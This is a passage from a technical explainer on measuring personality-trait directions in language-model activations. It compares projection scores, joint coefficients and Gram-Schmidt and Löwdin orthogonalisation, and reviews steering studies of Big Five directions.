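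The sum of the squared projection scores can also be too small. For two directions with overlap g, it lies between 1 − g and 1 + g times the squared length of the reproduced part. For example, the activation v₁ − v₂ has squared length 0.8, but its projection scores are 0.4 and −0.4, whose squares add up to only 0.32. For v₁ + v₂, the squared length is 3.2 and the scores are both 1.6, so their squares add up to 5.12.

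Squaring the joint coefficients doesn't help. It happens to give 4 for h = 2v₁, where one coefficient is zero, but for v₁ + v₂ it gives 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 3.2. The correct formula for the squared length is

c₁² + c₂² + 2g c₁c₂,

and the last term, 1.2 in this case, belongs to both traits together. Multiplying each trait's projection score by its joint coefficient does give products with the right total, but a product can be negative, and a trait with a share of −5% is hard to explain to anyone.

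Quantum physicists have the same difficulty with states built from overlapping components, where squared coefficients no longer work as probabilities. Torun (2025), in *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, replaces the overlapping vectors with orthogonal ones and squares the scores along those. Many sets of orthogonal vectors could be used, and the shares depend on which set is chosen.

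### Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation

*Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) divides the methods into sequential ones, which take the vectors one at a time, and "democratic" ones, which treat all the vectors alike. The best-known sequential method is Gram-Schmidt. It keeps the first direction as it is, removes the second direction's component along the first, and rescales the result to length 1. It then removes the third direction's components along both new directions, and so on.

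If honesty comes first, the helpfulness direction becomes (v₂ − 0.6v₁) / 0.8 = (0, 1, 0), and the activation scores 2 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness. If helpfulness comes first, the honesty direction becomes (v₁ − 0.6v₂) / 0.8 = (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the scores are 1.6 for honesty and 1.2 for helpfulness. The squared scores add up to 4 in both orders, but helpfulness accounts for none of that total in the first order and 36% of it in the second.

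The first trait in the order keeps its projection score, and the last gets its unit-length unique-effect vector. Traits in between have the earlier directions removed but not the later ones. Seven traits have 5,040 possible orders, so a researcher who tried several could pick the one that best supports a preferred interpretation.

Gram-Schmidt is still the right method when there is a reason for the order. If helpful answers in the extraction data were also longer, one could extract a direction for length, put it first, and measure what helpfulness adds. Gram-Schmidt then assigns everything the two directions share to length, which is a sensible precaution if length is a nuisance variable. It would be much harder to justify putting honesty before helpfulness this way.

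### Löwdin orthogonalisation and Gram-whitening

The main democratic method comes from quantum chemistry, where Per-Olov Löwdin used it on overlapping electron orbitals. *LOCU* (2026), which applies it to the reward and constraint directions in a reinforcement-learning method, writes it compactly. In the present notation the new directions are the columns of

E = V G^(−1/2),

where G^(−1/2) is the symmetric, positive matrix that gives G⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. The new directions are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1) because EᵀE = G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2) = I. They reproduce exactly the same activations as the old ones, and reordering the traits merely reorders the results.

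To compute G^(−1/2), we find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G, replace each eigenvalue λ with 1/√λ, and reassemble the matrix. For two directions the eigenvalues are 1 + g and 1 − g, here 1.6 and 0.4. The new honesty direction is roughly 1.19v₁ − 0.40v₂ = (0.95, −0.32, 0), and the new helpfulness direction is roughly −0.40v₁ + 1.19v₂ = (0.32, 0.95, 0). The original directions are 53.1 degrees apart, and the method turns each outwards by 18.4 degrees to make them perpendicular.

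The activation's scores along the new directions are

Eᵀh = G^(−1/2)s,

or about (1.90, 0.63). The formula makes half of the correction that leads from projection scores to joint coefficients, in the sense that multiplying by G^(−1/2) a second time gives c. The squares are 3.6 and 0.4, so honesty gets 90% of the squared length and helpfulness 10%. Torun calls such shares *Löwdin weights*. Regression has a related technique, relative weight analysis. As *The relevance of basic numerical skills for fraction processing* describes it, the analyst transforms correlated predictors into orthogonal variables that stay as closely related to the originals as possible, and obtains shares that add up to the explained variance.

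Helpfulness receives its 10% even though the honesty direction alone reproduces the activation perfectly, because the method treats the two directions symmetrically. Löwdin weights are a fair convention for dividing what the traits share, but they can't be used to determine which trait the shared part "really" came from.

The method does have one strong mathematical justification. No other orthonormal set is closer to the original vectors than the one it produces, measured by the sum of squared distances. This is the Carlson-Keller theorem, which *Geometry of the canonical Van Vleck transformation* (2014) proves in an appendix. In the example, the sum is about 0.21 for Löwdin's directions and 0.40 for Gram-Schmidt's. But directions close to the originals may still measure the traits poorly, because the formula uses only the original directions and not the underlying activations. Erogullari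 and colleagues instead refit their concept vectors with a penalty on overlap, and monitor how well each vector still separates images with the concept from images without it. They warn that too large a penalty would probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts.

*Gram-whitening*, which Nghiem and colleagues apply to changes in trait scores during fine-tuning, is the same multiplication by G^(−1/2). Whitening generally means transforming variables to make them uncorrelated and give them equal variances. Gram-whitening does this if the activations vary equally in every direction, because the correlation between two traits' projection scores then equals the overlap between their directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so whitened scores may well remain correlated.

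Another option is to remove only part of the overlap. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) compares five treatments of Big Five directions, including Gram-Schmidt and full Löwdin orthogonalisation. One of them, "soft whitening", replaces G in Löwdin's formula with (1 − γ)G + γI, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the overlap of 0.6 between honesty and helpfulness would fall to 0.37. Another treatment leaves pairs with small overlaps alone and, for the other pairs, subtracts only a fraction of the shared component. With a fraction of one half, the helpfulness direction would become v₂ − 0.3v₁ before rescaling, and its overlap with honesty would be 0.35. Bhandari and colleagues designed these treatments for steering, where the choice between them has to depend on their behavioural effects. If partial removal is used for scoring, the squares still don't add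 up.

For the activation h = 2v₁, whose squared length is 4, the methods compare as follows.

| Scores | Honesty | Helpfulness | Sum of squares | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection scores | 2 | 1.2 | 5.44 | How far does the activation extend along each direction? |
| Joint coefficients | 2 | 0 | 4 | How much of each direction does the best-fitting combination need? |
| Unit unique-effect vectors | 1.6 | 0 | 2.56 | How far does it extend along the part of each direction that the other trait can't reproduce? |
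| Gram-Schmidt, honesty first | 2 | 0 | 4 | What does helpfulness add to honesty? |
| Gram-Schmidt, helpfulness first | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4 | What does honesty add to helpfulness? |
| Löwdin | 1.90 | 0.63 | 4 | How does the squared length divide if no trait has priority? |

### Noise in the joint coefficients

Joint coefficients seem to give the best answer in this example, since they recover exactly how the activation was made. They are also more sensitive to noise. Suppose that each number in the activation contains independent random noise with variance σ². A projection score then has noise variance σ², because the trait direction has length 1. The joint coefficient for honesty uses the reading vector (1, −0.75, 0), whose squared length is 1.56, so its noise variance is 1.56σ². For two traits the factor is

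1 / (1 − g²).

The variance inflation factor is only 1.25 at an overlap of −0.45, the strongest overlap between the two groups of traits in Nghiem and colleagues' models. At an overlap of 0.9 it is 5.26, so a researcher would have to average about 526 responses to match the precision of a projection score averaged over 100.

With an overlap of 0.9, the activation 2v₁ has projection scores of 2 and 1.8 and joint coefficients of 2 and 0. If noise raises the second projection score from 1.8 to 1.9, the coefficients become 1.53 and 0.53, so an error of 0.1 shifts about half a unit from honesty to helpfulness. At an overlap of 0.6, the same error would give coefficients of 1.91 and 0.16. Errors in the two coefficients tend to have opposite signs when the overlap is positive, so a rise in one trait's coefficient with a matching fall in the other's may be due to noise.

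Statisticians call this factor the *variance inflation factor*. *Brain rhythms define distinct interaction networks with differential dependence on anatomy* treats values between 2.5 and 5 as indicating moderate correlation. For two trait directions, this range corresponds to overlaps from 0.77 to 0.89.

With more than two traits, checking the overlaps pair by pair isn't enough. If two directions are orthogonal and a third lies halfway between them, the largest overlap between any pair is 0.71, which would suggest a factor of 2. But the third direction is an exact combination of the other two, so G has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. When G has an inverse, its diagonal entries give the correct factor for each trait, taking all the others into account. The ten directions in *PERSONA* are an obvious case to check, because if those for extraversion and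 introversion were exact opposites, a joint fit could not assign a unique coefficient to either.

The directions also contain errors, as Braun's comparison of sample sizes showed. The joint fit depends entirely on the difference between the two trait directions. When they have an overlap of 0.9 and are estimated from only 100 pairs of responses, that difference may be little larger than the change in one direction when it is re-estimated from new samples.

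Shrinking the overlaps in G before inverting it, as in soft whitening, makes the coefficients more stable. With γ = 0.1, an overlap of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the error of 0.1 in the second projection score changes the helpfulness coefficient by 0.29 instead of 0.53. But shrinking also biases the coefficients, so even without noise, the activation 2v₁ gets coefficients of 1.58 and 0.52 instead of 2 and 0.

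### Dependence on the set of traits

A trait's joint coefficient depends on which other traits the researcher includes in the fit, while its projection score does not. Suppose the activation is h = v₃, where v₃ is the direction of a third trait, confidence, and has an overlap of 0.5 with the honesty direction. If the researcher fits honesty alone, its coefficient is 0.5. If the researcher fits the same activation with both honesty and confidence, the coefficient for honesty is (0.5 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 0 and the coefficient for confidence is 1.

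Leaving out a trait generally shifts its coefficient onto the remaining traits, in proportion to how well their directions can approximate the missing one. A large remainder can be a sign that this has happened. In the example without confidence, the remainder contains 75% of the activation's squared length. But with seven directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, the remainder is usually large anyway, and the researcher can't tell from its size which trait is missing.

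Adding a near-synonym causes a different problem. Suppose the honesty and candour directions have an overlap of 0.95, and an activation of length 2 points exactly halfway between them. Honesty gets a coefficient of 1.97 when fitted alone, but honesty and candour get 1.01 each when fitted together. The activation is the same in both fits, but anyone comparing the two honesty coefficients might wrongly conclude that the model had become half as honest.

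Including overlapping directions can also change a component's sign. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* reports regressions on three related measures of the wording of survey items. For items about leadership, one measure had a standardised weight of 0.84 without the other two and −0.10 with them. For items about motivation, its weight went from −1.35 to 0.27. The algebra is the same for a trait decomposition, although it fits the many numbers in one activation rather than many survey items.

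This dependence can be used deliberately. Including directions for answer length, formality or topic in the fit keeps differences in those properties out of the trait coefficients, if the directions are well estimated. Because of the same dependence, joint coefficients from two studies are comparable only if both used the same set of directions.

### Which scores to report

The best default is to report projection scores together with the Gram matrix, G. Projection scores have the least noise, they don't depend on which other traits are on the list, and a reader who has G can compute the joint coefficients or Löwdin scores from them. If G is invertible, the three kinds of score are invertible transformations of one another. An ordinary least-squares model that predicts an outcome from the complete set of scores therefore makes the same predictions from any of the three, although its weights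 differ.

Projection scores can't show that one trait is present beyond what the others account for. A researcher making that claim should report joint coefficients alongside the projection scores, list every direction in the fit, and give the diagonal entries of G⁻¹. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* cites similar advice from Courville and Thompson, who recommend reporting structure coefficients or simple correlations alongside regression weights. When a trait has a high projection score and a joint coefficient near zero, the activation does extend along that trait's direction, but the other traits on the list are enough to explain this.

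Percentages should be computed from orthogonalised directions, using Gram-Schmidt if there was a reason for the order of the directions before anyone saw the scores, and Löwdin otherwise. If a diagonal entry of G⁻¹ exceeds about 5, merging the overlapping traits or dropping one of them is usually better than reporting separate coefficients. This cutoff is a rule of thumb, and more overlap is acceptable when averaging over thousands of responses than when scoring a single reply.

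## Measuring whether the directions are independent

When trait directions overlap only slightly, projection scores and joint coefficients nearly agree. Researchers often also take small overlaps as evidence that the directions are independent. *PERSONA* uses the cosines between its ten directions to verify that they represent independent personality dimensions, and Erogullari and colleagues read a cosine near zero as "orthogonality and independence". But "independent" can mean at least four different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

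| Claim | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear independence | No direction is a combination of the others, so every activation has exactly one set of joint coefficients | The directions |
| Orthogonality | Every pair of directions has an overlap of zero | The directions |
| Statistical independence | One trait's score for a text is no help in predicting another trait's score | The directions and the model's activations on some collection of text |
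| Independence under intervention | Changing one trait in the model leaves the expression of the others unchanged | The model's behaviour after the change |

Linear independence is the weakest of these claims about the directions themselves. Orthogonal directions always have it, but so do two directions with a cosine of 0.99. Estimated directions almost always have it too, because a little sampling noise is enough to stop one from being an exact combination of a few others. In practice, it matters how close the directions are to being linearly dependent. *PERSONA* found strongly negative cosines between directions for opposite ends of a dimension, such as extraversion and introversion. At a cosine of −0.95, joint coefficients would have about ten times the noise variance of projection scores.

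Only experiments that change the model, such as steering, can test independence under intervention. The other claims need only directions and activations.

### Correlated scores along orthogonal directions

Suppose a researcher scores many texts for two traits. The covariance between the two projection scores is

cov(s₁, s₂) = v₁ᵀΣv₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with the variance of each number on the diagonal and the covariances between numbers everywhere else. This is proportional to the overlap only if activations vary equally in every direction, a condition that Gram-whitening also needs and that real activations don't meet.

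Scores along orthogonal directions can be correlated. For example, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the two numbers in the activation each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.5. It is also possible for directions to overlap and their scores to be uncorrelated. The directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, but if the two numbers still have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.75, the scores have a covariance of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. The overlap makes the scores rise together, and the negative covariance between the two numbers cancels this effect.

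In a more realistic case, activations have a variance of 100 along one dominant direction, perhaps for the length or formality of a reply, and 1 in every other direction. Two orthogonal trait directions that each have a cosine of only 0.1 with the dominant direction will have scores with a correlation of about 0.5. The Gram matrix doesn't show this correlation, because its entry for two orthogonal directions is zero. The correlation also depends on the text. Honesty and helpfulness scores might be correlated in customer-service conversations but not in fiction, although the overlap between the directions is the same in both.

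Even uncorrelated scores can depend on each other. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that with three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor statistical independence implies the other. Their example of orthogonal directions with dependent scores uses activations spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, scored along two perpendicular axes. By symmetry, the scores are uncorrelated. But if the first score is 0, the second can be anything from −1 to 1, whereas if the first is 0.9, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44, because their squares can't add up to more than 1. In thousands of dimensions this particular dependence is negligible, since a single score is hardly ever a large fraction of the activation's length.

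Their example of the reverse, where the directions overlap but the scores are independent, also uses activations of length 1. One version uses v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have an overlap of 0.6. A coin flip decides whether the activation's first number is 0.6 or −0.6, and a separate random draw gives a number t between −0.35 and 0.35. The second number is t − 0.45 if the first is positive and t + 0.45 if it is negative, and the third brings the length to 1. The score along v₁ is then ±0.6, depending only on the coin, and the score along v₂ is 0.8t, depending only on t, so the scores are independent.

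The correlation matrix of the scores is an obvious first check. Teneggi and Sulam describe a test based on betting for dependence that correlation can miss. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that real pairs of values differ from pairs put together as if the two values were independent. If they are independent, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is strong evidence of dependence. Teneggi and Sulam use the test on an image classifier's output and its score for a concept, but it would also work for two trait scores.

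They also test *conditional* independence. A classifier's output for "dog" may depend on the concept "stick" overall, but not once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known. Similarly, honesty and helpfulness scores might be correlated only because both rise with formality. A researcher who found this would have learned about the collection of text, but perhaps little about either trait.

### The causal inner product

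The ordinary overlap has another weakness, at least in a model's last layer. A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from the dot product of the last activation with that word's *unembedding vector*. If we stretched the unembedding vectors along some direction and shrank the activations along it by the same factor, every dot product, and so every probability, would stay the same, but the angles between directions would change. The training objective doesn't determine which of these equivalent versions of the model has the right angles.

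Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the *causal inner product* to deal with this. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, write it as

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b,

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Stretching the space changes a, b and Σ together, and the result stays the same. The aim is for *causally separable* concepts to have a causal inner product of zero. Two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. A word's language and the gender of the person it refers to are a plausible example, since one can translate "king" into French without making it "queen".

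An example shows why the causal inner product uses the inverse of the covariance. Let each vector be a·v₁ + b·v₂, with v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) as before, where a and b vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The causal inner product of v₁ and v₂ is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, which reflects the independence of a and b even though the two directions overlap.

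The projection scores of these vectors have a correlation of 0.88, because each score includes some of the other ingredient. The joint coefficients are a and b, which are uncorrelated. So anyone who claims that two trait scores are statistically independent has to specify which type of score they mean. If a network adds separate traits along overlapping directions, the joint coefficients can vary independently even though the projection scores do not.

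Marinov and colleagues computed causal inner products between the directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages, such as English–French, and for three non-linguistic concepts. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the directions for two language pairs were usually nearly orthogonal if the pairs had no language in common. The exceptions tended to involve related or poorly represented languages.

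The near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the directions are causally separable. As Lee and colleagues report, Golechha and Nandi observed that directions for random concepts also become nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. Whitening the unembedding vectors, which turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal too. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely instead on the pairs that deviate from orthogonality. This is a better argument, since chance would explain values near zero but not deviations that follow the relationships between languages.

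The theory applies only to the last layer, while most trait directions come from the middle layers of the network. One can compute a similar inner product in those layers from the covariance of the activations, but the mathematical results that link it to causal separability don't apply there.

### Theory and chance

Theory gives reasons to expect networks to use nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that vary separately. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model of language in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next word. They argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours some equally good solutions over others, and that this can make the representations of independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. That would make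 ordinary angles meaningful after all. But honesty and helpfulness probably aren't independent, since honest text is probably more helpful than average, so an overlap between their directions wouldn't contradict the theory.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask how an image model must represent concepts to recognise them in new combinations. For example, many training pictures show a cat on a person and few show a person on a cat, but the same classifiers should recognise both animals and people in either. The paper assumes that simple linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts work on all of them, and give the same probabilities whichever of the permitted sets of combinations they were trained on. It proves that, with standard training, each image's representation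 must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the differences between a concept's vectors must be orthogonal across concepts. The paper calls the requirement of equal probabilities an idealisation. The CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of vision models had this structure only in part, and having more of it correlated with better performance on unseen combinations.

This argument requires every combination of the concepts to be possible, but it does not require the concepts to be independent in the training data. It is therefore more relevant to warmth and talkativeness than to honesty and sycophancy, because it may be impossible for an answer to be both sincere and shamelessly flattering.

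Small overlaps are poor evidence for either theory, though, because random directions have them too. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.017, so 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.033 and 0.033. We would expect an overlap of 0.02 both from a network that separates two traits perfectly and from two directions unrelated to the traits.

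Published overlaps are often larger than that. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.09 between Big Five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, and describes the directions as weakly correlated on average. A low mean can hide large overlaps between individual pairs, because positive and negative cosines cancel, and because nine pairs at 0 and one at 0.9 would also average 0.09. The pattern of overlaps is more informative than the mean. It was similar in all four models tested, with correlations between 0.898 and 0.986. Random directions would not produce the same pattern in four models, although similar extraction prompts might.

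Random directions also set too low a baseline. Trait directions come from activations, which vary much more along some directions than others, so even unrelated differences between texts tend to point in similar or opposite directions. If activations vary as though they had only 100 equally important dimensions, unrelated differences will have typical cosines of 1/√100 = 0.1, and a value of 0.09 is unremarkable. Researchers can estimate the right baseline by repeatedly shuffling the "positive" and "negative" labels among their responses, recomputing the directions, and measuring how much they overlap.

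### Effective rank

With ten traits there are 45 overlaps, so researchers like to summarise them in a single number. The *effective rank* estimates how many separate directions a set really amounts to. One common version divides each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix by their total to get shares p₁, …, pₙ and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The result is n for n orthogonal directions, whose shares are all equal, and 1 for n copies of the same direction. Dividing the result by n gives a percentage.

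*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, uses effective rank to compare three sets of traits in three model families. Two personality frameworks, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, gave effective ranks of 97 to 99%, while an ad hoc collection of traits gave 85%. According to the abstract, independence comes mainly from the design of the framework, not from the model. This is plausible, because an ad hoc list can contain near-synonyms, while the designers of a personality test try to avoid measuring the same thing twice.

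The abstract doesn't give the definition behind the 97%, and how impressive that figure is depends on the definition. Some researchers use the eigenvalues of G, as above, and others use the singular values of V, which are the square roots of those eigenvalues. Another measure, the *participation ratio*, divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. For two directions with an overlap of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the three measures give these results:

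| Measure | Effective number of directions | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the singular values | 1.89 | 94% |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues | 1.65 | 82% |
| Participation ratio of the eigenvalues | 1.47 | 74% |

If every pair of Big Five directions had the same positive overlap, an effective rank of 97% would mean an overlap of about 0.13 when calculated from the eigenvalues, but about 0.3 when calculated from the singular values. Few people would call the directions "nearly orthogonal" if every pair overlapped by 0.3.

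The percentage also falls as the list of traits grows. If every pair overlaps by 0.3, the eigenvalue version gives 86% for five traits and 67% for twenty. Unless the lists were equally long, part of the gap between the psychological frameworks and the ad hoc set could come from the difference in length.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting and hiding an error, and computed a difference of means for each pair. In Qwen3-8B, the participation ratio for the whole set was 10.3, or about 1% of the maximum. This corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31, and five traits with the same root-mean-square cosine would score 72%. Randomly chosen sets of these concepts had a mean cosine of only about 0.07, because positive and negative values largely cancelled. Both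 measures are accurate, but the mean cosine suggests that the directions are nearly independent, while the participation ratio suggests that they overlap heavily.

Taking traits from a psychological framework doesn't guarantee small overlaps either. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found clear correlations between some Big Five directions, such as agreeableness and openness, and Bhandari and colleagues describe substantial dependence among Big Five directions in versions of Llama and Mistral. These studies differ from the workshop paper in more than the choice of traits, and the extraction method alone can change the overlaps considerably. It would be more convincing to extract directions for all three frameworks with one published method and equally long lists, and to report the full table of cosines with the effective rank.

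### Overlap from the extraction data

Traits that occur together in the extraction data can end up with overlapping directions even if the network represents them separately. For the celebrity photographs (the CelebA collection), Erogullari and colleagues compare the correlations between 40 yes-or-no labels with the cosines between concept vectors, and they find other examples besides beards and neckties. High cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth often occur together, and their vectors are very similar. The vectors for moustaches and make-up, which rarely occur together, point in nearly opposite directions.

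The arithmetic is simple for the difference of means. Suppose a network represents a beard by adding (1, 0) to the activation and a necktie by adding (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal. Half of the pictures show beards, and two thirds of the bearded men wear neckties, compared with one third of the people without beards. The average with a beard minus the average without one is then

(1, 0) + (2/3 − 1/3) × (0, 1) = (1, 1/3).

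By the same reasoning, the necktie vector is (1/3, 1), so the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. A correlation of only 1/3 between the labels makes the vectors overlap substantially, even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

Something similar probably happens with traits. A response that a model writes to be honest is likely to be more helpful than one it writes to be dishonest, so the honesty direction will contain some helpfulness. Researchers could easily check this by having the judge rate every response for all the traits, instead of only the one it was meant to show. If the honest responses also score higher for helpfulness, researchers can select responses so that helpfulness is equally common in the honest and dishonest sets, or fit the activations to all the trait ratings at once, which would recover (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example. Any overlap that remains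 after either correction is better evidence about the model itself, which may have learned to merge traits that occur together in its training text.

Using the same comparison text for several traits also makes their directions overlap. If each direction is the trait's average activation minus the same neutral average, all the directions share the subtracted term. When two trait averages and the neutral average differ from the overall average by the same amount but in unrelated ways, the two trait directions have a cosine of 0.5. This may be why Marinov and colleagues claim near-orthogonality only for pairings without a common language.

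Scherbakov and colleagues note that a direction for calm, computed against the average of many other emotions, mostly represents positive rather than negative feeling, because most of the other emotions are negative. They therefore contrast calm with anxiety in stories that share the same setting and characters. Some shared content remains, because the direction that accounts for the largest share of their vectors' squared length, between 22.8% and 24.6% in three models, still separates good from bad, such as earning trust from breaking it. As a check, they used product reviews to compute a direction from one-star to five-star ratings, and its cosine with the average concept vector was about 0.3 in the middle layers. A shared component for approval or disapproval would also help explain why Nghiem and colleagues' favourable traits all overlap positively.

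Directions can also be orthogonal because the extraction method made them so. Erogullari and colleagues penalized overlap between their concept vectors, which made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal, and the vectors still detected their concepts nearly as well as before. The same activations therefore support both overlapping and orthogonal sets of directions. Low overlap is evidence about the network only if the extraction method was not designed to produce it.

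### The split-half test

All of these measurements treat the directions as known, but the directions are estimates. Two nearby directions might represent different concepts, or one concept estimated twice with different noise. To find out, one can split each concept's data in half and compute a direction from each half. One can then compare the distance between two estimates of the same concept's direction with the distance between the directions of different concepts.

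Scherbakov and colleagues estimated the direction for each of all 1,036 concepts twice in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They split the 1,000 stories for each end of a pair into two halves of 500 and made one estimate from each half. The median cosine between the two estimates of a concept was 0.994 to 0.995. They then measured the cosine between each concept's direction and its nearest neighbour's, taking the two directions from different halves so that shared noise could not make them look more alike. For every concept in every model, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, with both measured as the sine of an angle.

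This test shows that no two concepts are duplicates, which is far weaker than showing that they are independent. If two estimates of a concept have a cosine of 0.997, the sine of the angle between them is about 0.077. A neighbouring concept 2.4 times as far away has a sine of 0.19, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.98. Two directions that close would pass the test and be linearly independent, but their joint coefficients would have about 25 times the noise variance of their projection scores.

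The split-half test also covers only sampling noise. Two language models wrote the stories, and when Scherbakov and colleagues extracted a concept's direction separately from each writer's stories, the median cosine between the two directions was only about 0.87. This difference is much larger than the one between halves, and more data from the same writer would not reduce it. A change of writer may shift neighbouring concepts in the same way, which would preserve the distance between them, but the test can't show whether it does.

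With little data, noise makes traits look more independent than they are. Two estimates of the same concept's direction, each from eight stories per end, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, even though such directions already separated new stories quite well. If each trait's self-agreement (the cosine between two such estimates) is 0.43, two traits with a true overlap of 0.6 would show an overlap of only about 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26, assuming their errors are unrelated. Dividing the measured overlap by the square root of the product of the two traits' self-agreements corrects for this. The self-agreements have to come from samples of the same size as those used to compute the directions, because estimates from half the data agree less well.

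## Testing independence by steering the model

To test independence under intervention, a researcher steers the model along one trait's direction, has a judge rate the answers for every trait, and then repeats this for the other directions. The results form a table with one row per steered trait and one column per rated trait. The diagonal entries are the *target effects*, such as the change in honesty from steering along honesty. The other entries are *cross-trait effects*, which would all be zero under full independence.

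The judge has to rate text, because scoring the steered activations at the same layer would only reflect the overlaps between the directions. In the running example, adding the honesty direction raises the helpfulness projection score by 0.6 whatever the model then writes. If helpful behaviour follows the projection score, steering along honesty should raise rated helpfulness about 0.6 times as much as equally strong steering along helpfulness. If it follows the joint coefficient, steering along honesty shouldn't change rated helpfulness at all.

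These predictions compare two entries in the same column, both in units of rated helpfulness. Published studies tend to compare entries in the same row, such as the changes in honesty and helpfulness. That assumes a point on one rating scale is equivalent to a point on the other.

Steering with random vectors of the same length would be a useful control, because steering strongly enough in any direction damages the text. A judge may mistake that damage for carelessness or anxiety.

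### Two studies of the Big Five

Several pairs of the ten vectors in *PERSONA* are far from orthogonal, although the paper calls the vectors approximately orthogonal and claims that their effects are causally independent. The cosine is 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", 0.601 between "nervous" and "careless", and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless". A cosine of 0.751 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, whereas orthogonal vectors are 90 degrees apart. The paper attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. That may well explain the overlaps, but they are still large.

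The main test of independence used one pair of traits in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers held the coefficient of the "outgoing" vector at 1 and varied that of the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Each one-unit increase in the "compassionate" coefficient raised the agreeableness rating by about 5.3 points out of 100 and the extraversion rating by about 0.6. The researchers call the second effect statistically insignificant, although its 95% confidence interval, from 0.4 to 0.8, excludes zero. Steering at five adjacent layers gave nearly the same result, but these are hardly separate experiments.

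Another test used a pair with a large overlap. Steering along "nervous" with a coefficient of 2 raised rated nervousness by 83.8 points, from 13.0 to 96.8, and rated carelessness by 15.4 points, from 2.8 to 18.2.

Bhandari and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B forwards and backwards along each Big Five direction, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers to interview-style personality questions from 1 to 5. They measured the effect on each trait as its rating under forward steering minus its rating under backward steering. In Llama, steering along the openness direction raised openness by 3.1 and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. For each of the five directions, the largest effect on another trait was between 85% and 113% of the effect on the target trait.

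They then made the five directions exactly orthogonal with Löwdin's method and steered again. The openness direction now raised openness by 2.9 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. These are the full results for Llama after orthogonalisation, with the target effects in bold.

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **3.67** | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
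| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | **2.89** | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | **3.00** | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | **3.25** | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | **2.90** |

The largest cross-trait effect in each row tends to overstate how much steering affects the other traits, because it is the largest of four noisy numbers. The twenty cross-trait effects in this table have an average size of 2.2, which is about 70% of the 3.1 average for the five target effects and still far from independence.

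The table also contains evidence that overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Overlap between two directions is symmetric, but the cross-trait effects depend on which direction the model is steered along. Steering along openness lowered neuroticism by 3.00, while steering along neuroticism lowered openness by only 1.38.

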